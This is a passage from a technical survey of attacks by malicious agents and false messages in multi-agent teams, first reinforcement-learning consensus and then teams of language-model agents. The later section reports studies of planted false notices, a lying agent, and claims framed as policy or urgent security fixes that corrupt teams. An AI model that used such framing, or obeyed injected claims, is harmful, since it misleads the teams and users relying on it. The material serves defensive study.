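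Once a team identifies a bad agent, it can cut that agent's links in the graph. *BARD-MARL*, the detector for traffic-light teams, can do this without retraining the other agents, which reduces the flagged agents' reach to zero. Flagging the right agents is harder. The detector looks at how each agent behaves and how highly the trained network scores each link. In a grid of 25 traffic lights where faulty agents coordinated their actions, behaviour alone worked best, and it rated a random faulty agent as more suspicious than a random honest one 91.7 per cent of the time. With 100 lights, the two kinds of evidence combined did so 98.2 per cent of the time. These faulty agents acted on false observations or took the wrong actions, so they may be easier to spot than an agent that misbehaves only in its messages.

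Removing links can also hurt honest agents. If a detector wrongly flags agents 2 and 4 in the grid, agent 1 loses both its neighbours and can no longer communicate. If it correctly flags agent 5, the other eight form a ring and can still reach one another, but agents 2 and 8 are now four hops apart instead of two. With K = 2, they could no longer exchange information.

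## False messages between neighbours while agents are learning

If agents exchange messages while they learn, a false message can change the honest agents' policies, and the damage remains after the malicious sender is cut off. These messages are usually parameters, the numbers an agent adjusts as it learns. If the team has already finished training, cutting off the sender ends the harm because the honest agents' policies have not changed.

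### Learning a team value from private rewards

*Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) considers teams without a central trainer. Every agent can see the state of the environment and everyone's actions, but each knows only its own reward. The team's goal is to maximise the agents' average reward, so an agent that learned only from its own reward would pursue the wrong goal.

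Each agent has an actor, which is its policy, and a critic, which estimates how much future reward the team can expect from a given state. In the simplest version the critic's estimate is V(s) = φ(s) · vᵢ, where φ(s) is a list of numbers describing state s and vᵢ is the list of parameters agent i has learned. In the form most later work uses, the critic changes in two steps:

ṽᵢ = vᵢ + α [rᵢ + γV(s′) − V(s)] φ(s)

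new vᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ ṽⱼ

In the first step, agent i corrects its estimate using its own reward rᵢ and the next state s′, with a step size α that shrinks over time. It then sends the corrected estimate ṽᵢ to its neighbours and averages the estimates they send with its own, using weights cᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The agents can estimate the team's average reward in the same way. The actor uses these estimates to determine whether an action turned out better than expected.

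For example, suppose there are nine agents, numbered 1 to 9, and each always earns a reward equal to its number. Each agent keeps a single estimate of the team's average reward. The local step pulls agent 1's estimate towards 1 and agent 9's towards 9, while averaging pulls all nine estimates together. As the step size shrinks, the estimates settle on 5, the true average, without any agent revealing its reward.

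Zhang and colleagues proved that the method converges when the critic has this linear form. They also listed robustness against malicious attacks among its advantages, since it has no central controller to attack. The averaging step is still used. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025), for instance, applies it to the critics of a deep reinforcement learning method.

### One agent that never averages

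Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, showed that the method is not robust. Their malicious agent learns from its own reward, which it may invent, and sends the resulting parameters to its neighbours, but it ignores what they send back. The other agents' estimates provably converge to the malicious agent's, so the whole team learns to maximise that agent's reward instead of the team's average reward.

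As in the CommNet example, one agent that never adjusts can outweigh eight that do. Suppose all nine agents hear one another and average with equal weights, and agent 1 keeps sending an estimate of 100. With a constant step size α, the honest agents settle at

(100 + 8α × 5.5)/(1 + 8α)

where 5.5 is their own average reward. This comes to 58 for a step size of 0.1, 93 for 0.01 and 99 for 0.001. The honest agents' only resistance comes from their local corrections, and these shrink with the step size, while averaging stays as strong as before. The shrinking steps that guarantee convergence in an honest team therefore hand the team to the attacker.

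If agents hear only their neighbours, this takes longer but ends the same way. Late in training on the three-by-three grid, local corrections are negligible. Suppose agent 1 keeps its value δ away from the others' starting value, while each other agent averages its own value and its neighbours' equally. Agent 9, in the opposite corner, has then shifted by 3 per cent of δ after four rounds, by more than half after 19 and by 90 per cent after 51. If all nine agents were linked, its shift would pass half of δ after six rounds and 90 per cent after 20.

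Figura and colleagues also tested the attack on five agents with neural-network critics. Each agent had to reach its own target cell on a 6-by-6 grid without collisions. After 200 episodes of training, all five reached their targets when everyone was honest, but when one agent was malicious, only that agent reached its target. All five agents received messages directly from one another, so the simulation does not test how the attack spreads over several hops. The theorem covers that case, provided the links connect the whole team on average.

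### Trimmed averaging

An obvious remedy is to ignore extreme values. Zhang and Sundaram (2011), in *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries*, analysed a rule of this kind for networks that average a single number. Each agent assumes that at most F of its neighbours are malicious. In every round it

1. compares its neighbours' values with its own;
2. drops the F largest of those above its own value, or all of them if there are fewer than F;
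3. drops the F smallest of those below its own value in the same way;
4. averages the remaining values with its own.

Suppose agent 5 holds 5 and receives 4, 5, 6 and 805, with F = 1. It drops 805 and 4, then averages its own 5 with the remaining 5 and 6 to get 5.33. The 4 was honest, but agent 5 cannot distinguish it from a false value.

A malicious value above every honest one is always among the F largest, so it is discarded. Any malicious value that is kept must lie between honest ones, so the honest agents' values stay within their starting range whatever the attacker sends. The agents need to know nothing about the network beyond their own neighbours. The limit F applies to each neighbourhood separately, so a large, sparse network can contain many malicious agents in total.

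### Which graphs allow agreement

Staying within the honest range is of little use if the agents never agree, and on some graphs trimming prevents agreement even when every agent is honest. In the nine-agent grid, suppose the top row holds 0, the middle row 5 and the bottom row 10, with F = 1. Each agent in the top row receives one 5, from the agent below it, and drops it as the highest value, so it stays at 0. Each agent in the bottom row drops the 5 from above as the lowest value and stays at 10. Each agent in the middle row drops the 0 from above and the 10 from below, so it stays at 5 and the rows never agree.

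The grid fails because each agent in the top and bottom rows has too few neighbours outside its own row. Zhang and Sundaram call a graph r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. They proved that trimmed averaging brings the honest agents to agreement if the graph is (2F + 1)-robust, even if malicious agents send different values to different neighbours. This works because, between the group of honest agents with the highest values and the group with the lowest, at least one agent has 2F + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group. Up to F of them may be malicious and trimming may remove F more, which leaves at least one honest outside value to move the agent's own value.

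With F = 1, the graph must be 3-robust, but the grid is only 1-robust. The graph becomes 3-robust if agents 4, 5 and 6 are linked to every other agent and the other six are linked only to those three. Of any two non-overlapping groups, the smaller has at most four members. If it includes agent 4, 5 or 6, that agent has at least five neighbours outside the group. If it includes none of them, each of its members has those three as outside neighbours. This graph needs 21 links, compared with 12 in the grid and 36 if every agent is linked to every other.

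*Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) gives the maximum robustness of a graph with a given number of agents. Nine agents can be at most 5-robust, which a fully connected team achieves, so (2F + 1)-robustness can protect against at most F = 2 malicious neighbours per agent.

Many links or alternative routes are not enough to guarantee that agents will agree. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) gives the example of two fully linked groups in which each agent also has one partner in the other group. With four agents in each group, an attacker would have to remove four agents to split the network, yet the graph is only 1-robust. Each agent drops its partner's value, so the two groups never agree. Such cases seem unusual, since the paper also shows that large random networks become r-robust and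 r-connected at about the same density of links.

They also proved that checking whether a given graph is r-robust is coNP-complete for any r of 2 or more. Two groups that break the condition are easy to verify once found, but no known method can efficiently show that none exist. A team of nine has 9,330 pairs of groups to check, and a team of thirty has about 100 trillion. *A Sample-Based Algorithm for Approximately Testing r-Robustness of a Digraph* (2022) offers a faster test that can distinguish clearly robust graphs from those that are not r-robust, but it cannot settle borderline cases.

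A designer who chooses the links can avoid having to check whether the graph is r-robust. Zhang and Sundaram showed that an r-robust graph stays r-robust when a new agent joins with at least r links, so the designer can start with a small r-robust team and add agents one at a time. Checking is a more serious difficulty for robots whose links depend on their positions.

### Why trimmed learning is only approximately right

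A critic usually has many parameters, and trimming each one separately can let a malicious neighbour push the estimated value outside the range of honest estimates. Suppose a critic has two parameters and the current state has features (1, 1), so the estimated value is their sum. Agent 5 holds (5, 5) and its honest neighbours send (4, 6), (6, 4) and (5, 5), all of which give a value of 10. A malicious neighbour sends (6, 6). Neither number is larger than the largest honest one, so trimming with F = 1 removes the 4 but only one of the two sixes in each position. Agent 5 averages the remaining numbers and ends up with (5.33, 5.33), which gives a value of 10.67.

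*Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by comparing the values that the parameters give for the current state. In the example, agent 5 would compare values of 10, 10, 10 and 12, and drop the 12. On a (2F + 1)-robust graph, the method keeps the honest agents' estimates bounded and brings them into agreement, and the policies end up within some distance of a local optimum for the honest team. The proof assumes that the malicious agents' policies eventually stop changing, but an attacker could keep changing its policy.

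No method can remove the remaining error entirely if agents themselves may be malicious. Hairi, Fang and colleagues (2024) proved this in *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks*, even for a team in which every agent receives messages from all the others. In the team whose rewards are 1 to 9, suppose agent 1 is malicious but follows the protocol. The honest agents' average is then 5.5. If agent 9 is the malicious one and also follows the protocol, the honest average is 4.5. Agents 2 to 8 receive the same messages in both cases, so they must reach the same answer, which is wrong in at least one of them.

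That proof sets a demanding standard, since the malicious agent does nothing visibly wrong. A companion result, more troubling in practice, shows that with one malicious agent in a team of nine, no method can guarantee that the rewards of more than seven of the eight honest agents count at all. Suppose eight agents earn nothing and agent 9 earns 90. If agent 9 is honest, the average is 10, but the others can't tell its estimate from a lie. Trimmed averaging drops the estimate, and the others learn policies that ignore the rewards of the only agent earning any.

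Hairi and colleagues tested a trimmed method on ten agents, two of them malicious, in a navigation task. The method did best overall, and even against an attack designed to shift trimmed averages, its error was close to that of plain averaging without an attack. Their proof covers only critics with one parameter, while the tested critic used 40 features. Another rule, Krum, picks the received estimate closest to the others. With Krum, the honest agents agreed closely on a poor estimate, so agreement alone is weak evidence that a team has learned correctly.

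### Comparing copies that arrive by different routes

*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Haejoon Lee and Dimitra Panagou, obtains an exact result by assuming a weaker threat. All the agents are honest, but an attacker on the communication channels can alter or drop at most F transmissions per time step across the whole network.

After its local update, each agent sends its parameters to its neighbours. In a second round, it forwards everything it received in the first, labelled with the original sender. Agent 9 may then hold several copies of agent 1's parameters, at most one from each neighbour. It accepts the most common version only if it has at least r − F identical copies. It then averages the accepted parameters with its own.

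The number r describes the graph. For any two agents, count the routes of at most two hops between them, which means their direct link, if they have one, plus the neighbours they share. The method needs r to be greater than 2F, and it requires that

- every pair of agents has either at least r such routes or at most r − 2F − 1;
- the pairs with at least r routes connect the whole team.

With F = 1 and r = 3, every pair of agents must have at least three routes between them or none, and an agent accepts a message when two copies match. The grid does not meet this condition, because no two agents in it have more than two routes between them. The graph in which agents 4, 5 and 6 receive messages from every agent does, because every pair has at least three. In that graph, agent 9 receives agent 1's estimate through agents 4, 5 and 6. If the three copies are 5, 5 and 805, agent 9 accepts 5. A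 single altered transmission can corrupt only one of these copies, so agent 9 can never receive two matching false copies.

Requiring each pair of agents to have either at least three routes between them or none keeps acceptance mutual. If agents 1 and 9 had exactly two routes, the attacker could corrupt one copy in one direction only, so that agent 1 accepted agent 9's parameters but agent 9 rejected agent 1's. Some agents' rewards would then count for more than others', even though no false values had entered the averages. Trimming has the same problem because each agent decides separately which values to drop.

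Since the filter removes every altered message, the agents learn as if they were exchanging honest messages over a fixed pattern of links. Lee and Panagou prove that with linear critics, the value and reward estimates converge with probability one to the same limits as without an attack. The policies then converge to a stable point of the attack-free learning process. As is usual for actor-critic methods, these policies may not be optimal, or the same ones that a run without an attack would have found.

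Their graph condition is also easy to check. A computer can count the routes for all pairs of agents by multiplying the table of links by itself and adding the original table. The work grows as the cube of the number of agents. For thirty agents, the computer examines 435 pairs of agents instead of 100 trillion pairs of groups.

In the experiments, ten agents had to form a circle around a landmark, and each earned more the closer it was to its assigned place. Three agents were linked to everyone when F = 1, and five when F = 2, with the choice of agents changing every 20 episodes. The attacker added a positive offset to the parameters sent over F of agent 1's links. Over 10,000 episodes and five training runs, the new method matched the rewards of a team that faced no attack. Plain averaging, trimmed averaging and the projection method based on the work of Figura, Lin and colleagues all settled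 at lower rewards, even though the communication graphs were robust enough for trimmed averaging.

The attack was simple, but that matters less here than for a learned filter, because no choice of false numbers can get past the count of matching copies. The limit on the attacker matters more, since with ten agents and F = 1, the guarantee allows interference with only one of the 96 transmissions that the 24 links carry over the two rounds. The method also requires far more communication. In the nine-agent version of this graph, relaying adds 246 sets of parameters per time step to the 42 that plain averaging delivers. Digital signatures would expose an altered message with less overhead, although they could not replace one that the attacker had dropped.

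Relaying doesn't protect against a sender that lies about its own parameters. If agent 1 sends 805 to everyone, its honest neighbours relay it, and agent 9 receives three matching copies. The exact result therefore doesn't contradict the impossibility proof of Hairi and colleagues, which concerns malicious agents. Lee and Panagou cite that proof as their reason for assuming honest agents.

### Telling each neighbour something different

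A malicious agent can also equivocate, sending different values to different neighbours. Suppose agent 4, one of the three well-linked agents, sends the value 5 to agents 5 and 9, and the value 50 to agents 6 and 8. Agent 9 receives 5 directly, 5 via agent 5 and 50 via agent 6, so it accepts 5. Agent 8 receives 50 directly, 5 via agent 5 and 50 via agent 6, so it accepts 50. The two honest agents accept different values from the same sender, even though each compared the copies it received.

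An agent can equivocate only if it has separate links to its neighbours. If agent 4 transmits by radio and all its neighbours hear the same signal, they all receive the same number, true or false. This is called local broadcast, and *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya, 2019) examines how much it helps. In the paper's problem, each agent starts with a 0 or a 1, and all honest agents must settle in finite time on the same value, which some honest agent must have started with. Every agent knows the graph, and messages travel in regular rounds.

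By a classical result, a team with f malicious agents and separate links can reach agreement if and only if it has at least 3f + 1 members and a connectivity of at least 2f + 1. Connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network. Khan and colleagues proved that under local broadcast, agreement is possible if and only if every agent has at least 2f neighbours and the connectivity is at least 3f/2 (rounded down) + 1.

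| Malicious agents | Separate links: team size | Separate links: connectivity | Local broadcast: neighbours per agent | Local broadcast: connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

In the nine-agent grid, each corner agent has two neighbours and the connectivity is 2, so the agents can reach agreement despite one malicious agent under local broadcast but not over separate links. If all nine agents hear one another, they can tolerate two malicious agents over separate links and four under local broadcast.

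An example with three agents and separate links shows why equivocation is so damaging. If agent 1 tells agent 2 "0" and agent 3 "1", agent 2 will report to agent 3 that agent 1 said "0". Agent 3 cannot tell whether agent 1 equivocated or agent 2 is lying. Under local broadcast, agents 2 and 3 would both hear the same transmission from agent 1.

Overhearing also exposes agents that tamper with messages they relay. Khan and colleagues illustrate this with five agents in a ring, one of them malicious. Agent 1 sends a message to agent 4 by two routes, one through agents 2 and 3 and the other through agent 5. If agent 3 changes the message, agent 2 overhears the change and reports it to agent 1. Agent 1 knows that either agent 2 or agent 3 is lying, but not which. Since only one agent is malicious, agent 5 must be honest, so agent 1 can trust messages from agent 4 that arrive through agent 5.

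Local broadcast forces a sender to give all its neighbours the same message, but that message can still be false. In the 2021 attack by Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, the malicious agent sent all its neighbours the same parameters and still took over the team, so local broadcast would not have stopped it. Trimming limits such an agent whether or not it sends different messages to different neighbours.

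Whether a malicious agent can equivocate depends on the hardware as well as the protocol. A team that broadcasts in the CommNet sense may still send each message as eight separate network transmissions, and a malicious member could make all eight different. Even on a shared radio channel, an attacker with a directional antenna might reach one neighbour without the others hearing. Khan and colleagues also analyse the case where only some malicious agents can equivocate, and its requirements lie between those for the cases where all of them can and where none can.

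## Teams of language models that exchange text

When the agents are language models, a receiver reads a false claim as text and may repeat it in its own words. In the experiments below, researchers gave general-purpose models roles through prompts instead of training them together by reinforcement learning, so the models did not learn from a shared reward how much to rely on one another. The protocol still determines which agents receive each agent's messages, but a receiver usually sees the individual messages instead of an average. Nobody can calculate in advance how much a message will influence the receiver, and limiting message size gives little protection because a false message can be as short as a true one.

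### How a false claim travels

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. For example, if the false claim is that a data source has moved, an agent may write code that fetches data from the wrong place without ever mentioning the move. A filter that searches for the claim's original wording would miss this.

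In one experiment, researchers planted an outdated notice in one agent's instructions and tracked its spread through six common frameworks for building agent teams. In chains, the notice spread one agent at a time. In teams with a central agent, it jumped to the other agents once the central agent had adopted it. Where all the agents received one another's messages, it spread almost at once. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the notice, even in some teams that had a reviewer.

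Xie and colleagues model this spread as a contagion. An agent that does not yet hold the claim adopts it in the next round with probability

1 − Πⱼ (1 − βsⱼ)

where sⱼ is the probability that agent j holds the claim, β is the chance that hearing it from one agent is enough, and the product covers every agent the receiver hears. Take the team of nine under broadcast, with β = 0.37, the value fitted to fully connected teams, and let agent 1 keep repeating the claim. Ignoring the small chance that an agent drops the claim, each honest agent holds it with probability 0.37 after one round and 0.86 after two. If the honest agents never repeated it, the second figure would be 0.60. In CommNet's average, seven honest messages dilute the false one. In this model they never count against it, and any that repeat it help it spread.

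The model leaves out honest agents who know the claim is false and contradict it, but they may not help much. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, gave five agents partial views of an object's movements, which together were enough to work out where it ended up. Two agents saw the last move, and in some runs one of them lied about it. A majority of the other four agents found the right place in 72.5 per cent of runs when both witnesses told the truth, but in 14.2 per cent when one lied. By the last round in those runs, 70.7 per cent of statements from the three agents who had not seen the move endorsed the lie, and 25.4 per cent endorsed the honest witness.

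In a further test with GPT-5.5, the deceiver's false statement lowered accuracy even though the deceiver left before the discussion began. The remaining four agents reached the right answer in about 31 per cent of runs, compared with 78 per cent when the same agent left without giving any information.

Claims can also change or disappear as agents pass them on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that ideas spread less when they had to pass through one intermediary than when the first carrier could message everyone. The content of the ideas often changed as agents restated them.

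### MESA: which link does the most harm?

*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) treats the team as a directed graph and ranks its links by how much harm false information would cause if it entered through each one. A defender who can check only a few links could then start with the highest-ranked ones.

To measure the harm, Li and colleagues first ran each task without interference. They then ran it again while another language model rewrote the messages on one link to make them relevant but wrong. The attack succeeded if the team now failed a task it had previously got right. They used eight graphs:

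| Graph | Agents | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 4 |
| Ring | 5 | 5 |
| Hub | 5 | 8 |
| Hierarchy | 6 | 10 |
| Hybrid | 6 | 14 |
| Mesh (every agent sends to every other) | 5 | 20 |
| Random, fairly even connections | 7 | 22 |
| Random, a few well-connected agents | 7 | 20 |

The main task was customer service, in which agents with different roles decided 20 cases about refunds, exchanges and repairs. Each agent saw only the records its role required. An attack on one link succeeded about 35 per cent of the time in the chain and 10 per cent in the mesh. When identical agents instead debated a question they could all see, the average success rate was at most about 7 per cent.

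The mesh was tested under a different attack from the fully connected teams in which Xie and colleagues saw rapid spread, which may explain its low figure. In the mesh, altering one link leaves three of the sender's four teammates with its true message. A compromised sender could falsify all four copies, as the agent with the planted notice in effect did. The mesh result is therefore evidence about a channel attack on one link, but little evidence about a malicious broadcast. Earlier work summarised in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) found that moderately sparse graphs can suppress errors while keeping useful information.

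MESA ranks links without records of past attacks by combining eight measures, six of which come from the graph alone. Three of these raise a link's score: how many of the shortest paths between agents use it, whether any other route exists, and how long the detour would be. The other three lower the score when the sender and receiver have many links, because well-connected agents have more chances to compare information. The last two measures come from trial runs without an attack, and are how much accuracy drops when the researchers remove the link and when they replace its messages with uninformative text.

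For each measure f, MESA ranks the team's links on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 the riskiest, and gives link e the plain average of its ranks:

score(e) = (1/8) Σ_f r_f(e)

For the yes-or-no measure, r is 0 or 1. In a one-way chain of nine agents, 20 of the 36 shortest paths use the link from agent 4 to agent 5, while only eight use the link from agent 1 to agent 2. If all nine agents broadcast, each link lies on one shortest path and the links tie on all six graph measures, so only the trial runs can distinguish them.

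The trial runs contributed most of the ranking's accuracy in sparser graphs too. The table gives the percentage of successful customer-service attacks that entered through the chosen links.

| Links chosen | MESA | Graph measures only | Random choice | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33.9 | 16.9 | 15.5 | 39.6 |
| 20% | 42.9 | 24.9 | 22.0 | – |

### Protecting a few links

A defence that chooses the right link must still recognise the false message to stop an attack. Li and colleagues placed a detector on the chosen links to check whether each message agreed with the receiver's other evidence, and replaced flagged messages with a neutral placeholder.

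| Links protected | Attacks prevented | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, chosen by MESA | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

Protecting a fifth of the links worked almost as well as protecting all of them, but about two-thirds of attacks succeeded in both cases. The detector was therefore a bigger limitation than the choice of links. MESA's advantage over random choice is uncertain because the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, running from 21 to 44 per cent and from 0 to 29 per cent.

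An attacker who knows which links are protected can target the others. In one test, the defender protected two links and the attacker corrupted three. On the chain, ring and hub, an attacker who followed MESA's ranking without knowing which links were protected succeeded 9.2 per cent of the time, compared with 58.3 per cent for one who knew. Drawing the two protected links at random from the four highest-ranked before each run lowered the informed attacker's success rate to 47.8 per cent but raised the uninformed attacker's to 12.8 per cent.

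The ranking helped little where agents shared information. In a software task where every agent had the specification, it covered only 1.2 percentage points more successful attacks than random choice. On the two random graphs, its scores were clearly related to actual harm for only one of five models. Protection also helped little when attackers could use only links that outsiders might realistically reach. It cut their success rate from 16.3 to 10.4 per cent in the hub graph but made no difference in the ring, hybrid or mesh.

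### AEP: learning whom to avoid

MESA keeps the graph fixed, whereas *AEP* (Agent Exchange Protocol) lets each agent change whom it contacts. Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) designed AEP for agents that have different owners and know only part of the network. Each agent looks for peers that seem relevant and trustworthy, and checks what they send before storing it. It then records the outcome in a signed log, which it uses to guide later choices and shares with other agents.

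Wang and colleagues compared AEP with direct messaging, in which an agent sends requests to particular peers it knows, and with broadcast, in which it sends them to every peer it knows. The tasks involved writing code in a medium-sized network, which had 16 honest agents in the main experiments. Malicious agents behaved normally until another agent contacted them, then returned plausible but wrong information. The researchers also tested the two older methods with Qwen3Guard, a small language model that screens messages for unsafe content.

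The table shows what percentage of its attack-free score each team lost and what percentage of contacts were with malicious agents early and late in the experiment. The runs with no malicious agents are the baseline, so their loss is zero by definition.

| Method | Score lost, 10% malicious | Score lost, 40% malicious | Malicious contacts, 10% malicious | Malicious contacts, 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
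| Direct | 1.7 | 100 | 33.3 → 33.3 | 33.3 → 33.3 |
| Direct, with filter | 35.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 → 33.3 | 33.3 → 33.3 |
| Broadcast | 0 | 35.0 | 13.3 → 13.3 | 40.0 → 40.0 |
| Broadcast, with filter | 0 | 30.0 | 13.3 → 13.3 | 40.0 → 40.0 |
| AEP | 0 | 3.5 | 16.7 → 0 | 50.0 → 0 |

AEP agents initially contacted malicious peers more often than broadcasting agents did, but later avoided them completely. The other two methods could not act on bad experiences, so their contact rates never changed. The comparison does not show how much of AEP's advantage comes from its more elaborate design, because a broadcasting team that ignored peers after a bad answer might have done nearly as well.

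The filter was poorly suited to this attack because it screens for unsafe content, and the false answers contained none. It helped somewhat when 40 per cent of agents were malicious, but at 10 per cent it raised direct messaging's loss from 1.7 to 35.7 per cent. That increase may be partly chance. The standard runs had only six tasks, and direct messaging scored 67 out of 100 in the main comparison, so one task falling from full marks to zero would have cut the score by a quarter. Direct messaging's own losses were also erratic, rising from almost nothing to the entire score while its rate of malicious contact stayed the same.

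Wang and colleagues tested their own protocol and did not try attackers designed to beat it. Such an attacker could, for instance, give good answers until it had a strong record and then start lying.

### What matches the results from trained teams

In both trained teams and teams of language models, a few links can matter much more than the rest. Trained teams such as T2MAC learn to rely on certain channels, whereas MESA's customer-service team depends on certain links because its designers gave each role different records. Overlapping information helps both kinds of team resist false messages. The Gaussian-process filter and AME need it to expose or outvote a false message, and the language-model teams that shared their task information were harder to mislead. Fixed defences also lose much of their value once an attacker knows them, as happened with the message filter of Xue and colleagues.

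Dilution also has a close parallel in teams of language models. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave one of three debating agents a false passage. The debate was no more accurate than a majority vote among three copies of the model that did not communicate, one of which had read the same passage. The team appeared to resist the misinformation because the two agents that had not read the passage outnumbered the misled one.

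Experiments with language models have measured how far a false claim spreads in a team with a hub, which the papers introducing HAMMER, IMAC and MAGIC did not. When Xie and colleagues planted a false claim in the hub, the infection rate was 100 per cent in both frameworks they tested. When they planted it in an ordinary member, the rate was 9.7 per cent in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other. A language-model hub can leave out a false message it receives, whereas a hub that averages messages always passes on a fraction of it.

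The wording of a false claim can affect how often it corrupts a team's result, an effect with no counterpart in the trained teams. In LangChain, one of the chain frameworks, a false claim stated on its own corrupted the final result in at most 3.3 per cent of runs on any of three sets of tasks. The claim corrupted the result in 85 to 97 per cent of runs when the attacker presented it as company policy or as something an administrator had verified, and in every run when the attacker presented it as an urgent security fix.

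A written warning can also serve as a defence. Becker and colleagues found that a one-sentence warning that the information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 percentage points of accuracy when the agents voted. A brief warning also made agents almost immune to the self-spreading ideas that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested. CommNet's agents cannot read such a warning, so their developers would have to retrain them or add a filter.

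## The same malicious message under each protocol

Suppose nine agents all hold the correct value, 0. Agent 1 is compromised and sends a false value of 8 once, then behaves normally. In each round, every agent that receives messages moves its value halfway to the mean of the values it received. Only the protocol changes between cases, so any difference in harm comes from the protocol.

### The first round

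Under broadcast, each of the other eight agents receives one 8 and seven 0s. The mean is 1, so each moves to 0.5.

In this example of neighbourhood aggregation, the agents form a ring, and each receives messages only from the agents on either side. Agents 2 and 9 each receive an 8 and a 0. The mean is 4, so both move to 2, and the other six stay at 0.

In many-to-one messaging, agent 9 may be the only agent that listens and acts. It receives one 8 and seven 0s and moves to 0.5, and no other agent changes. Agent 9 could instead be a hub that averages the eight messages, sends the mean to every agent and uses it itself. Agent 1's false 8 then makes the mean 1, which moves each of the other eight agents to 0.5. If the attacker controls the hub, the members receive an 8 that is not averaged with any 0s, so all eight move to 4.

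With attention, suppose the false message gets a weight of 0.74 at every listener, as it could in TarMAC if its score were 3 higher than the others. The combined message is 0.74 × 8 = 5.92, and each listener moves to about 3.

The first three columns of numbers cover only honest agents. The last column shows where the whole team settles if the exchange continues and agent 1 stays honest. For attention, it assumes the weights become equal again after the first round.

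| Protocol | Agents shifted in round 1 | Shift of each | Total shift | Rounds to reach all eight | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.44 |
| One acting receiver | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | never | 0 |
| Hub, false message from a member | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hub, false message from the hub | 8 | 4 | 32 | 1 | 4 |
| Attention, weight 0.74 | 8 | about 3 | about 24 | 1 | about 2.6 |

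The false message causes the same total shift under broadcast and the ring. An agent with d neighbours moves by 4/d, and d agents hear the message, so the total is always 4. Broadcast spreads this harm over more agents, so each one moves less than the two affected agents in the ring.

The totals match only because every agent has the same number of neighbours. In the three-by-three grid, a false value of 8 from the corner moves two agents by 1.33 each, a total of 2.67. From the centre, it moves four agents by 1.33 each, a total of 5.33. The total doubles because the central agent has twice as many listeners, although none of them gives it extra weight.

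Broadcast and the ring also settle at the same value, because equal averaging spreads the error among the agents without changing its total. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) state the general rule in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*. If the weights each agent gives and the weights it receives both add up to 1, all the agents end at the average of their starting values. Here, the total error is 4 and there are nine agents, so each ends with an error of 4/9.

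Under broadcast, all nine agents are within 10 per cent of 4/9 after four rounds, while the ring takes 23. When the false message first reaches agents 5 and 6, on the far side of the ring, it moves them by only 0.03. A ring team that acts after one or two rounds would therefore have a large error near agent 1 and none on the far side.

### A sender that keeps lying

If agent 1 sends 8 in every round, the honest agents all drift to 8 under broadcast, in the ring and with a hub. Under broadcast, they pass the halfway point after 11 rounds, as in the CommNet example. In the ring, agent 1's neighbours pass it after four rounds and the farthest agents after 30. With a single acting receiver, agent 9 settles at only 1, because the seven honest senders never update and keep sending it 0.

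Real agents usually have some evidence of their own. Abedini and colleagues model this by letting each agent keep some weight on its starting opinion. The results below assume that every honest agent gives half its weight to its original opinion of 0 and half to what it hears. The results for broadcast and for a team with a hub come from their formulas, and the result for the ring comes from applying the same rule. In their model, the hub passes on a mix of what it hears and its own opinion.

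| Compromised agent | Where the honest agents settle | Total shift |
|---|---|---|
| The hub | 4 each | 32 |
| Any agent under broadcast | 0.89 each | 7.1 |
| Any agent in the ring | 2.14 for its neighbours, 0.05 for the farthest agents | 5.9 |
| An ordinary member of a team with a hub | 0.64 for the hub, 0.32 for the others | 2.9 |

Distance now gives lasting protection because the false value shrinks by about three-quarters with most hops. An ordinary member does the least total harm because the hub dilutes its message and each listener dilutes it again.

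Abedini and colleagues prove that, in any team of three or more whose honest agents are equally open to persuasion, a stubborn liar has the most influence as a hub, less under broadcast and the least as an ordinary member. If agents weight their peers equally, the liar's influence under broadcast or as an ordinary member falls towards zero as the team grows, but a compromised hub keeps its full influence on every member.

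### More listeners, more evidence

So far the agents have averaged whatever they received. If they take the median instead, the false message has no effect under broadcast, as in the CommNet example. In the ring, an agent that receives an 8 and a 0 has no majority to follow.

AME, the defence of Sun and colleagues, also relies on an honest majority. Under broadcast, each agent receives eight messages, so the honest ones can outvote three false ones. In the ring, each agent receives only two, so a single false message is enough to prevent an honest majority. Linking each agent to the nearest two, three or four on each side makes the ring denser, and with four it becomes broadcast.

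| Neighbours per agent | Shift of each listener in round 1 | Rounds to reach all eight | False messages a majority can outvote | Deliveries per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 18 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 36 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 2 | 2 | 54 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 72 |

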